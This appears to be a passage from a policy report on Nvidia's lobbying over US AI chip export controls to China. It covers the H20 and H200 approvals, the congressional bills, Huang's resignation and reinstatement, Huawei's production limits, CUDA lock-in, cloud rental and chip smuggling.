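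Nvidia has defended the H200 approvals by saying they came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Teter's account makes that defence less reassuring, because the more influence the buyers had over the conditions, the weaker the defence is.

Teter also confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use Maginfra and New Matrix, the two suspected smuggling fronts, as facilitators for H200 sales. When lawmakers asked about reports of smuggling, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. Preventing it matters if BIS wants to control who uses the chips, because a Chinese internet company with a licence could otherwise pass its H200s to the armed forces.

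### Huang's access to Trump

Huang first met Trump at the White House at the end of January 2025, when officials were already considering limits on the H20. A few days later, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, called for controls on the chip because of DeepSeek's success. In early April, Huang attended a fundraising dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. OPB (2025) reported on 9 April that the administration had decided to let Chinese companies keep buying the H20.

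The government imposed the licence requirement that same day. It kept the requirement in place after Nvidia announced on 14 April that it planned to produce up to $500 billion worth of AI infrastructure in the United States. The dinner and the investment plans gained Nvidia at most a few days' delay that month.

Huang had more success in July, when he met Trump and members of Congress. Nvidia then announced that it had assurances of H20 licences, Axios (2025) reported. The technology think tank ITIF praised the decision, arguing that blocking a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules had sent the wrong signal to companies and foreign markets.

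By then, fewer officials were in a position to object. The Wire China (2025) reported that the administration had gutted the National Security Council, which had driven export control policy, and that many specialists had left the Commerce Department. A former official compared the result to building a nonproliferation regime "with no physicists". Current and former officials also said that export controls had become less important than trade negotiations. These conditions probably favored a chief executive with a simple argument and direct access to the president.

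The loss of staff at BIS also hurt Nvidia, because even if the company persuaded Trump to allow a sale, BIS still had to process it. Licence approvals had almost stopped, and tens of thousands of applications were waiting.

Trump's approval of H200 sales to China followed a similar pattern. Lutnick said on 24 November 2025 that Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers" and would decide himself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Huang met Trump on 3 December and, separately, the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. Trump announced the approval five days later. Huang's meeting with Trump may have settled the decision, although officials had been discussing the idea since at least 21 November.

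Huang said in his House interview that Trump first asked for the government to receive 50% of the H200 proceeds. Huang suggested 15%, then accepted when Trump decided on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). On a $1 billion order, the reduction from 50% to 25% would be worth $250 million to Nvidia, about fifty times what it reported spending on lobbying in 2025. Trump's initial request may have been a bargaining tactic that he never expected Nvidia to accept.

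Huang called the chance to compete in China "a big gift" and valued the market Nvidia had left at about $100 billion a year. That is several times the most Nvidia has ever earned from China in a year, so it must be his estimate of what the market could become. He said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted 25% of Blackwell sales.

Critics have also pointed to Nvidia's gifts. *What Trump Did After the Nvidia Warnings* (Barber, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the company pledged $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, and suggests comparing how officials treated Nvidia with how they treated other companies that wanted to sell advanced chips to China. AMD, the obvious comparison, got the same 15% arrangement for its China chip and the same case-by-case review for the MI325X. That counts against the idea that the pledge bought Nvidia special terms,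 but the pledge may still have had an effect, because AMD could have benefited from a policy that Trump adopted mainly to please Nvidia.

Trump told the *New York Post* in December 2026 that he had thought about the government taking a stake in Nvidia. If it did, its decisions to permit or refuse sales would affect the value of its own shares.

### The GAIN AI Act

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act was the first big test of Nvidia's new lobbying operation in Congress. Senator Banks proposed it in 2025 as an addition to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so members try to attach measures that might never pass alone. The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in the version it passed that October.

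A chipmaker that wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China or another country under a US arms embargo would have needed to certify that:

- American buyers had been offered the chips first.
- There was no backlog of American orders for them.
- The sale wouldn't delay deliveries to American buyers.
- The foreign buyer wasn't getting a better price or better terms.

Suppose Nvidia had 20,000 chips to sell to a Chinese company while American startups were waiting for 5,000 of the same kind. Nvidia couldn't have made the certification until it had dealt with the American orders. If new American orders kept arriving faster than Nvidia could fill them, it could never have made the sale, so the requirement would have worked as a ban during a long shortage.

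Supporters summarized the proposal as "serve American buyers first; verify no domestic backlog or capacity harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025). They said it would ease shortages at home and help American companies innovate.

Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill would therefore restrict competition to solve a problem that didn't exist. If that were entirely true, the certification would have required little more from Nvidia than paperwork. A better objection is that "backlog" is hard to define. Customers order chips months before they need them, and sometimes order more than they need in case of shortages. A strict reading could have blocked exports even when no American buyer lacked chips.

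The White House had its own reasons to oppose the bill. David Sacks, its AI adviser, thought selling China less advanced chips helped keep it on American technology. The administration was also using chip exports in its trade negotiations, and a fixed legal test would have left it with less to offer. Officials urged lawmakers to leave the measure out.

Microsoft publicly supported the bill, and press reports in November 2025 said Amazon's cloud business backed it privately. Both companies buy large numbers of Nvidia chips and rent them out, so a rule that put American buyers first would have favoured them. A later version would also have made it easier for trusted American companies to send chips to their own data centres abroad. Anthropic also supported the bill.

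This split weakened Nvidia's claim to speak for the American technology industry. Two of its largest customers thought a limit on its exports would help them, and they had more lobbying experience than Nvidia. But Nvidia supplied most of their AI chips, so they had good reason to avoid a serious quarrel with it, which may explain why Amazon made its case quietly.

Huang told reporters on 3 December 2025, the day he met Trump, that the GAIN AI Act would hurt the United States even more than the AI Diffusion rule. Four days later, House and Senate negotiators released the final defence bill without the act.

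The way Congress assembles the NDAA helped Nvidia. A small group of leaders negotiates the final text, and they are reluctant to keep an unrelated measure if it could cost them votes or the president's signature. One important objector may therefore be enough to keep a measure out, and the White House sided with Nvidia. White House support was more useful for blocking measures than for passing them, since some of its own proposals, including one to stop states from regulating AI, failed in the same negotiations.

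Much of the GAIN AI Act soon reappeared in the January 2026 rule on the H200, which sets similar conditions on American orders and factory capacity and adds a volume cap. Nvidia accepted conditions similar to the act's, but it could still lobby to loosen them because BIS can change its own rule at any time, whereas only Congress could have repealed the act.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Trump's approval of the H200 prompted Congress to try again. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act that December. The committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, although Sacks opposed it and conservative commentators campaigned against it on social media.

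Mast's bill borrowed from the rules on arms sales, which require the administration to notify Congress before a large sale and allow Congress to pass a resolution to stop it. The committee's version would have required the administration to submit proposed licences for advanced AI chips to Congress, which would have had 30 days to object.

Congress would struggle to block a sale through this kind of review, because the president can veto a resolution against it and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Congress has never stopped an arms sale that way. The more immediate effect would be publicity, since officials would have to justify each licence to lawmakers before the chips were shipped. The public learned about the 879,000 chips that BIS had approved for China only when Mast's committee released the records.

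Banks led the effort in the Senate, and in July 2026 he got the AI OVERWATCH Act included in the Senate's NDAA for fiscal 2027 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

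Nvidia and AMD tried to repeat the success of 2025. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that they lobbied the administration in September to get the chip provisions removed or softened. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, made a similar case publicly in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026). He argued that Congress could protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry by passing a "clean" defence bill, one without unrelated additions.

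### Huang's resignation and return

The politics changed in November 2026, when the *New York Times* reported that US officials suspected Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive with whom Jensen Huang had had a relationship, of working for Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang has told lawmakers that he didn't believe she was a spy when they were in contact and didn't think he had given her sensitive or confidential information about Nvidia. The Chinese government denies that she was a spy.

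Jensen Huang resigned during the scandal. According to the *Times* report that Barber summarises, Trump had called him two days before Nvidia announced the resignation and urged him to fight for his job. Officials had already briefed the president twice about the relationship, the first time in late 2025.

Huang was chief executive again less than two weeks later. Stanciuc's *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (2026) describes how Trump and Vice President JD Vance pushed Nvidia's board to reinstate him. CNA's *Inside the ‘war room’ that lobbied Donald Trump* (2026) reports that a group of supporters had lobbied Trump for Huang's return, which surprised even Nvidia's most senior executives. Trump said US officials believed Huang posed no risk to national security, according to ABC News' *Nvidia general counsel faces questions from lawmakers about export controls* (2026).

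Huang's friendship with Trump had helped Nvidia with Republicans, but it then gave both parties a reason to investigate the company. ABC News reported bipartisan outrage at the reinstatement. When a reporter asked Mast whether Huang had convinced him that he was the best person to run Nvidia, Mast said no.

Senior Democrats on the two committees responsible for taxes and tariffs opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, as Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reported. They couldn't issue subpoenas while Republicans controlled Congress, but Democrats were due to take control in January 2027.

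Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the administration's remote-access rule of 16 November the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content, because BIS had been working on a replacement for the diffusion rule for well over a year, and officials would have struggled to write such a complicated regulation in a few days.

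Nvidia then tried to reassure Congress. On 30 November, the day before Huang's House interview, it announced larger export control and national security programmes (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). That day it also issued the press release accepting that Congress might limit its sales.

The interview lasted 12 hours. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republicans complained in another summary, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), that Huang couldn't recall basic facts about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. They also reported that he deferred to the government on the military uses of Nvidia's products. The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang’s Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* (2026) called him largely evasive but noted that his answers showed a close relationship with the White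 House.

Before Huang testified, the White House Counsel's Office emailed his lawyers to confirm that Trump didn't plan to claim executive privilege, a president's right to keep some communications confidential. The office also asked Huang to consider how his answers might affect foreign policy and national security. His lawyer said the office hadn't told him to withhold anything. Mast and John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China committee, released the transcript three days after the interview (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026).

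### Scott's support and the president's position

The leaders assembling the defence bill wanted Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, to agree before they added new export controls. He agreed on 3 December, the day Huang testified before his committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, described this as the first time Scott had signalled support for the chip bills.

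House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act and two other chip bills in the defence bill. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal writes that the act would ban sales of chips as capable as Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. On 4 December, the defence bill's final text was still to come, and neither chamber had voted on it.

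Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*, reports that on 1 December Trump played down calls for tighter controls on Blackwell. He said that Nvidia's coming chips would make Blackwell "obsolete fairly soon" and suggested he wasn't against selling it to China after that. He could stop the ban by vetoing the defence bill, but that would be a drastic step over one provision. He vetoed the NDAA in December 2020 for other reasons, and Congress overrode him.

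The ban would change little about Nvidia's current sales, because the administration doesn't license Blackwell chips for China and Nvidia has stopped shipping even the H200 there. The ban would mainly stop Trump from approving Blackwell sales later, whether as part of a trade deal or because Huang had persuaded him. If Trump signed the bill at the end of December 2026 and the ban lasted exactly 18 months, it would expire at the end of June 2028, while he was still in office. Blackwell would be an older chip by then, and Trump seems most willing to approve sales of older chips.

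### How much the lobbying achieved

Nvidia's record since 2025 is mixed, and other explanations are available for each of its successes.

| What Nvidia wanted | Result | What else influenced the decision |
|---|---|---|
| No licence requirement for the H20, April 2025 | Lost | DeepSeek's success and pressure from senators |
| Licences for the H20, July 2025 | Won | A deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets |
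| Approval of a Blackwell chip for China, autumn 2025 | Lost | Objections from senior officials |
| Approval of the H200, December 2025 | Won, but with a 25% charge | Huawei's progress and the prospect of revenue |
| No GAIN AI Act in the defence bill, December 2025 | Won | Opposition from the White House |
| No chip measures in the next defence bill | Close to losing on 4 December 2026 | The scandal, anger at the H200 approvals and Scott's support |

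Nvidia hoped to sell China the B30A, a less powerful version of its Blackwell chips. Trump considered raising the subject with Xi Jinping at their October 2025 meeting. According to press reports, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials advised against it, and Trump dropped the idea. Huang had the same access to Trump as in July and December, but this time Trump's advisers were firmly opposed.

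Nvidia's lobbying therefore seems to have worked best when it gave officials reasons to do what already appealed to them. Sacks believed in spreading American technology, Lutnick wanted China to depend on it, and Trump wanted deals and money. They might have approved some chip sales even if Nvidia had never hired a lobbyist. It is less likely that they would have chosen the H200 so soon after the H20, or settled for 25%, without Huang making the case in person.

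Nvidia had less influence in Congress than in the White House. The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act despite Nvidia's campaign, and Mast's committee approved the AI Overwatch Act almost unanimously, ten months before the scandal. The scandal can explain when Scott declared his support, but many members wanted limits before it broke. Nvidia won in 2025 because the White House was willing and able to block the measure for it, but by December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include such a measure.

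## Does selling chips keep China dependent on American technology?

Nvidia argues that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers on American technology, and that withholding them strengthens Huawei. The argument holds only if American controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, sales slow it down, and developers who use CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, tend to stay with it. There is reasonable evidence on how many AI chips China makes and why it doesn't make more, but much less on what Chinese companies would buy if both governments let them choose.

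### How many AI chips China makes

Huawei doesn't publish its output, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that it made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, and Nvidia's are far faster. In calculating speed, Huawei's 2026 output would equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia's would equal 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce a little under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch's margin of error.

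Epoch worked out the 2026 figure from the memory Huawei can get, since each type of Ascend chip needs a particular kind. The speeds below follow Epoch's method. The 910C's speed is based on the 300 petaflops that Caixin's *Huawei's Bold AI Bet Aims to Fill Nvidia's Void in China* (2025) gives for a 384-chip system.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | Speed (H100 = 1) | H100-equivalents |
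|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1.5 million** | | **880,000** |

For half of its chips, this estimate relies on a press report of Huawei's plans for the 950PR. Epoch inferred the smuggled memory from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, and calls that inference highly speculative. The total matches a Huawei forecast reported by the *Wall Street Journal*, but the forecast doesn't count actual shipments. Epoch's separate database of chip sales isn't an independent check either, because its Huawei figures combine other analysts' estimates.

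Earlier estimates were much lower. Chris McGuire, the former official who called the H200 approvals "astonishing", collected several in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the think tank where he now works, the Council on Foreign Relations. According to McGuire, the US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire used 400,000 as his main assumption and 800,000 as a deliberately high one.

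If Epoch is right, McGuire's aggressive case came true, and the Commerce Department's figure was too low by a factor of four. Part of the gap may exist because Epoch also counts the older and smaller Ascend 910B. Still, Nvidia can fairly say that American officials have underestimated Huawei. That doesn't mean Huawei is close to catching up, since even McGuire's aggressive case gave it only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025.

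Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese chipmakers produce, with Cambricon and others making the rest. On that assumption, China will produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

### Why China doesn't make more

An AI chip needs a processor and memory that can supply data as fast as the processor can use it. The best memory for this is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. The shortage of HBM limits Huawei more than the shortage of processors does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that Huawei's Ascend processors would need at most 20,000 silicon wafers a month from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026.

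Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Huawei had planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips that year, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, but Epoch thinks it has enough memory for only 430,000. Downing reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (25 November 2026) that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the supplier.

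The other difficulty is yield, the share of chips that work. American and allied controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC fits only about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei can compensate with a larger piece of silicon, but a larger piece is more likely to contain a defect. Suppose, as Epoch does for illustration, that 70% of phone processors of 137 square millimetres work. With the same density of defects, only about 18% of pieces of 665 square millimetres, roughly the size used in Huawei's 910C, would work. For pieces of 400 square millimetres, roughly the size used in the 950, the share would be 35%. By using the smaller size, Huawei evidently gave up some speed per chip to get more working chips.

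Chinese memory production should grow quickly. SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch uses, expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could then make about a million H100-equivalents a year, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030 has Huawei making 12 to 18 million. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but it would be at least 13 times what Huawei makes now, and enough to supply customers in other countries.

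### How much the H200 would add

An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so each counts as one H100-equivalent. The table compares several quantities of H200s with a year of Chinese production.

| Number of chips | Share of Huawei's 2026 output | Share of all Chinese output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 122,000, the most Nvidia is likely to have sold under licence by late October | 14% | 11% |
| 600,000, the stock reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | 68% | 55% |
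| 879,868, the H200s and AMD chips that BIS approved | 100% | 80% |
| 3 million, McGuire's scenario for one year | 341% | 273% |

In about six months, BIS approved roughly as much computing power for China as Huawei will make in 2026. The approved amount is actually slightly higher, because AMD's MI325X is about a third faster than the H200.

Comparing memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models, gives a similar result. The chips in Epoch's estimate have a combined bandwidth of about 3.9 million terabytes a second, as much as 800,000 H200s. Neither comparison accounts for Huawei's weaker software. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100 in practice, compared with 79% on paper.

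McGuire concluded that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Epoch's later estimates support this, although they start from higher Chinese production. But Nvidia's actual sales were far smaller. By October they had added perhaps a tenth to China's own production, which is useful to the buyers but too little to change the balance between China and the United States.

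### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

China was trying to replace American chips well before the October 2022 export controls. Its government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and raised about 204 billion for a second round in 2019. Huawei launched its Ascend chips in 2018, along with CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. The fund's third round, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan. The increase is consistent with the controls adding urgency, but funding was already rising before them.

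Huawei's statements partly support Nvidia's account. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told customers that export controls had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain or risk becoming obsolete. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, also found that Chinese chip development correlated with tighter American controls. The correlation is weak evidence that the controls caused the development, because demand for AI chips rose worldwide in the same years.

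Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow 60%, from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Nvidia, with almost no data-centre sales in China, roughly doubled its revenue. Cambricon's revenue grew by about 4,300% in a year, from a very low base. But Fortune (2025) reported Cambricon's results a week after Beijing had told Chinese companies to stop using the H20, so American controls weren't the only reason customers turned to Chinese chipmakers.

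The export controls also include two policies with opposite effects on Huawei. Limits on selling finished chips to China give Huawei customers, while limits on selling lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stop it from supplying them. Nvidia's argument is a reasonable objection to the limits on finished chips, but Huawei's shortages of memory and working silicon are evidence that the other limits have slowed it down. Someone who accepts all of this could support selling chips to China while tightening the controls on equipment.

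Congress is instead close to tightening both. Its leaders have agreed to add the MATCH Act and other bills to the defence bill. The act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The Dutch and Japanese governments would have 150 days to align their own controls with America's, Faisal reports.

### Whether sales would slow Huawei down

Nvidia can take business from Huawei only if Huawei would otherwise have made the sale. In 2026 Huawei has more orders than it can fill. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have all ordered from it, and Huawei admitted in September that it couldn't keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

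If Chinese companies want 3 million H100-equivalents in a year and Chinese chipmakers can supply 1.1 million, Nvidia could sell them 900,000 H200s and they would still be a million short. Huawei would still sell every chip it makes. Nvidia would start to displace Huawei only after selling 1.9 million, which would nearly triple the computing power available to Chinese companies that year. Sales large enough to hurt Huawei would therefore give China the computing power that supporters of controls want to keep from it.

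Even if it sold fewer chips, Nvidia could still reduce Huawei's profits somewhat. Buyers with limited budgets would have less to spend on Huawei's chips, and the Nvidia chips that BIS approved would have cost about $24 billion, twice what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in 2026. Buyers who can get Nvidia chips can also bargain with Huawei for lower prices. Lower profits would leave Huawei less to spend on developing its next chips, although the Chinese government could replace the money.

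The case for sales is stronger for the end of the decade. If Chinese memory production grows as Epoch expects, Huawei could have chips to spare by then, and each Nvidia sale would be more likely to replace a Huawei sale. But the H200 will be very old by 2030, so Nvidia would need permission to sell a newer chip.

Nvidia also warns that Huawei will use its Chinese revenue to sell chips abroad. As of late 2025, McGuire had found no evidence that any Chinese company operated a large cluster of AI chips in a data centre outside China, which is unsurprising while Huawei can't meet demand at home. McGuire thinks large H200 sales to China would make Chinese competition abroad more likely, because companies such as Alibaba would then have enough chips to build data centres in other countries.

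### How firmly CUDA holds developers

Few AI researchers write much CUDA code themselves. Most use PyTorch, a general programming framework, which uses Nvidia's software to run each operation on the chip. Moving to another chip is easy if its maker has written equally good versions of all those operations, but slow if some are missing or faulty. Software can also make a large difference to speed on identical hardware. SemiAnalysis measured one Nvidia system producing 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

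In the best-known attempt to switch away from Nvidia, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI reports that it couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek had trained its V3 model, the basis of the system that alarmed American investors in January 2025, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chip software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least a few years.

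Some Chinese developers have trained models on Chinese chips. Huawei, for example, trained its large model Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025. Large training runs on Ascend are therefore possible, but Huawei's engineers know the chips better than other developers do and had a commercial reason to persevere.

Developers can switch to Chinese chips more easily for running finished models than for training new ones. Running a model requires a smaller set of operations, and a fault does less damage than it would in the middle of a training run that lasts for weeks. According to Hugging Face, companies in China have begun to run leading open models on Huawei and Cambricon chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* found real competition in chips for running models, but reported that Chinese training chips still weren't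 good enough.

Huawei is also making it easier to switch. It opened CANN's code to outside developers in August 2025, and it is adapting its chips to work with PyTorch. The Ascend 950 can organise calculations in the way CUDA programs require, which earlier Ascend chips couldn't.

Epoch's account of how CANN could improve is probably the best support for Nvidia's position. Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips are finding CANN's faults for Huawei, as other developers have long found CUDA's for Nvidia. Because these Chinese developers often publish their models and methods, Huawei may learn more from them than Nvidia does from secretive American companies. Selling them H200s would reduce this effect but not end it, since developers who expect another ban would have good reason to keep testing Ascend.

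Chinese developers complain more about a lack of computing power than about software. DeepSeek named limited computing power as a constraint in a December 2025 technical paper, much as its founder had the year before. A company that is short of chips will use nearly any it can get, so its use of Ascend today is poor evidence that it would choose Ascend in an open market. Similarly, a company that buys Nvidia's H200s during a shortage may switch once it has a good enough Chinese alternative.

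### Beijing's influence over what companies buy

Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, in an interview quoted in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Estimates since then agree on the direction and little else:

- Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reported that Chinese chipmakers had delivered 1.65 million AI chips.
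- Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein put Nvidia's share at 39% in 2024 and projected 8% for 2026, with about 50% for Huawei, according to Park, in *The Great Decoupling*.
- Eric Xu said in September 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) noted that Huawei relied on its own data and admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to measure.

The first two figures must cover different markets or use different measures, unless Nvidia's share rose after 2024. Its share would differ depending on whether it was measured by chips, revenue or computing power, and would be highest by computing power because Nvidia's chips are faster.

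CUDA alone did not stop Nvidia from losing much of the Chinese market in about three years. The losses came from government restrictions rather than a new preference for Huawei. Washington stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips, and when it relented, Beijing held back imports of the H20 and then the H200. Chinese companies' large requests for H200s suggest that many of them still want Nvidia's products. This demand supports Nvidia's claim about CUDA, but Beijing's restrictions undermine its conclusion that selling chips keeps China dependent, since American permission to sell has little effect if the Chinese government limits how much its companies buy.

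In December 2025, McGuire argued instead that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to win approval for better chips. That now looks less likely, because Beijing has since got approval for a much better chip and rationed that one too. It could still be holding out for Blackwell, but if it is rationing imports to protect Huawei, offering more chips would mostly let it choose the mix of imported and domestic chips that suits it.

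### Renting Nvidia chips in other countries

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia's chips without importing them. A developer in Shanghai can send its data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result. American cloud companies have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power isn't an export, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore legally rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. eeNews Europe cites the Shanghai startup INF Tech as a widely discussed example.

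Renting chips to Chinese companies serves the aim of dependence better than selling them does. A Chinese company that owns an H200 can keep using it for years whatever Washington decides. If it rents one in Malaysia, it still writes software for Nvidia's chips, but it loses access when the contract ends or the US government intervenes. Beijing's import limits also don't apply to chips that stay abroad. The drawback for supporters of controls is that a model trained in Malaysia is just as useful to its Chinese owner as one trained in Shanghai.

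The threat of a cut-off already affects Chinese companies' behaviour. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (November 2026) reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia computing power abroad because they feared that the scandal over Huang would lead to new limits. One would expect this response if Chinese chips aren't yet a good substitute.

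The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act that January by 369 votes to 22, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that BIS could apply its existing controls to remote use of a product. *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, explains that BIS would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, described it as an attempt to fill a perceived gap in BIS's powers.

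BIS issued its own remote-access rule in November without waiting for the Senate, but that rule controls only the supply of chips to data centres. The act would let BIS regulate the rental itself, which would make the policy harder to challenge in court. Faisal reports that by early December, the version of the AI Overwatch Act heading for the defence bill included remote-access language backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a Republican from Pennsylvania.

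Closing this route would leave Chinese developers with fewer Nvidia chips and more reason to help Huawei improve CANN. The size of the effect is hard to predict because there is no reliable public count of how much computing power Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a scheme like banks' "know your customer" checks to enforce its existing rules and learn how companies get around them.

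## How much chip smuggling there is and what Nvidia has said about it

Some Chinese companies get restricted Nvidia chips from smugglers. In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of this, but in December 2026 he told Congress that smuggling happens. By then US prosecutors had obtained a guilty plea in one large case and brought charges in several others, and one estimate implied that there were around a million restricted chips in China.

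The total number of smuggled chips is hard to know because smugglers hide their shipments and their customers have no reason to report them. Prosecutors know only about the smuggling they detect, and researchers have to rely on indirect evidence.

### What Nvidia said in 2025

Huang made his best-known denial in Taipei in May 2025, when he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He argued that Nvidia's newest systems were too large to smuggle, since a rack of Grace Blackwell chips weighs nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack. He also said that buyers policed themselves because they wanted to keep buying from Nvidia.

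A rack's two-ton weight offers limited protection against smuggling, because lorries routinely carry such loads and customs officers see heavier machines every day. Whether a shipment is legal depends on who will receive it and where, and a false declaration can hide both. Customers can also get Nvidia's chips in servers that hold eight of them and weigh well under 200 kilograms.

There was already some evidence of diversion when Huang spoke. In February 2025 Singapore had charged three men with lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment, in transactions worth about $390 million. A minister said the servers might contain Nvidia chips. Nobody had been convicted, but Huang went further than saying that diversion was unproven.

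Over the following months, Nvidia began to argue that smuggling works badly, which could be true even if a lot of it was going on. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that smugglers had moved at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips to China in about three months. Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled products was a losing proposition, because it provided service and support only for authorised products. In August it called smuggling a "nonstarter" for similar reasons.

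Huang was still calling such data centres unworkable in June 2026. The lack of support does raise costs. But a buyer that lost a tenth of its chips each year and couldn't get any repaired would still have nine-tenths of its computing power after a year, and it could buy spares. A company with no legal way to get the same chips might well accept that.

In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips, which had first passed inspection in data centres outside China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of "phantom data centers" built to deceive it and its partners. It called the idea "farfetched" but promised to pursue any tip.

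### What prosecutors have charged and proved

In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations since Trump returned to office. It put the alleged smuggling at "billions of dollars' worth" of chips. The table shows how the Justice Department described four cases when it announced them.

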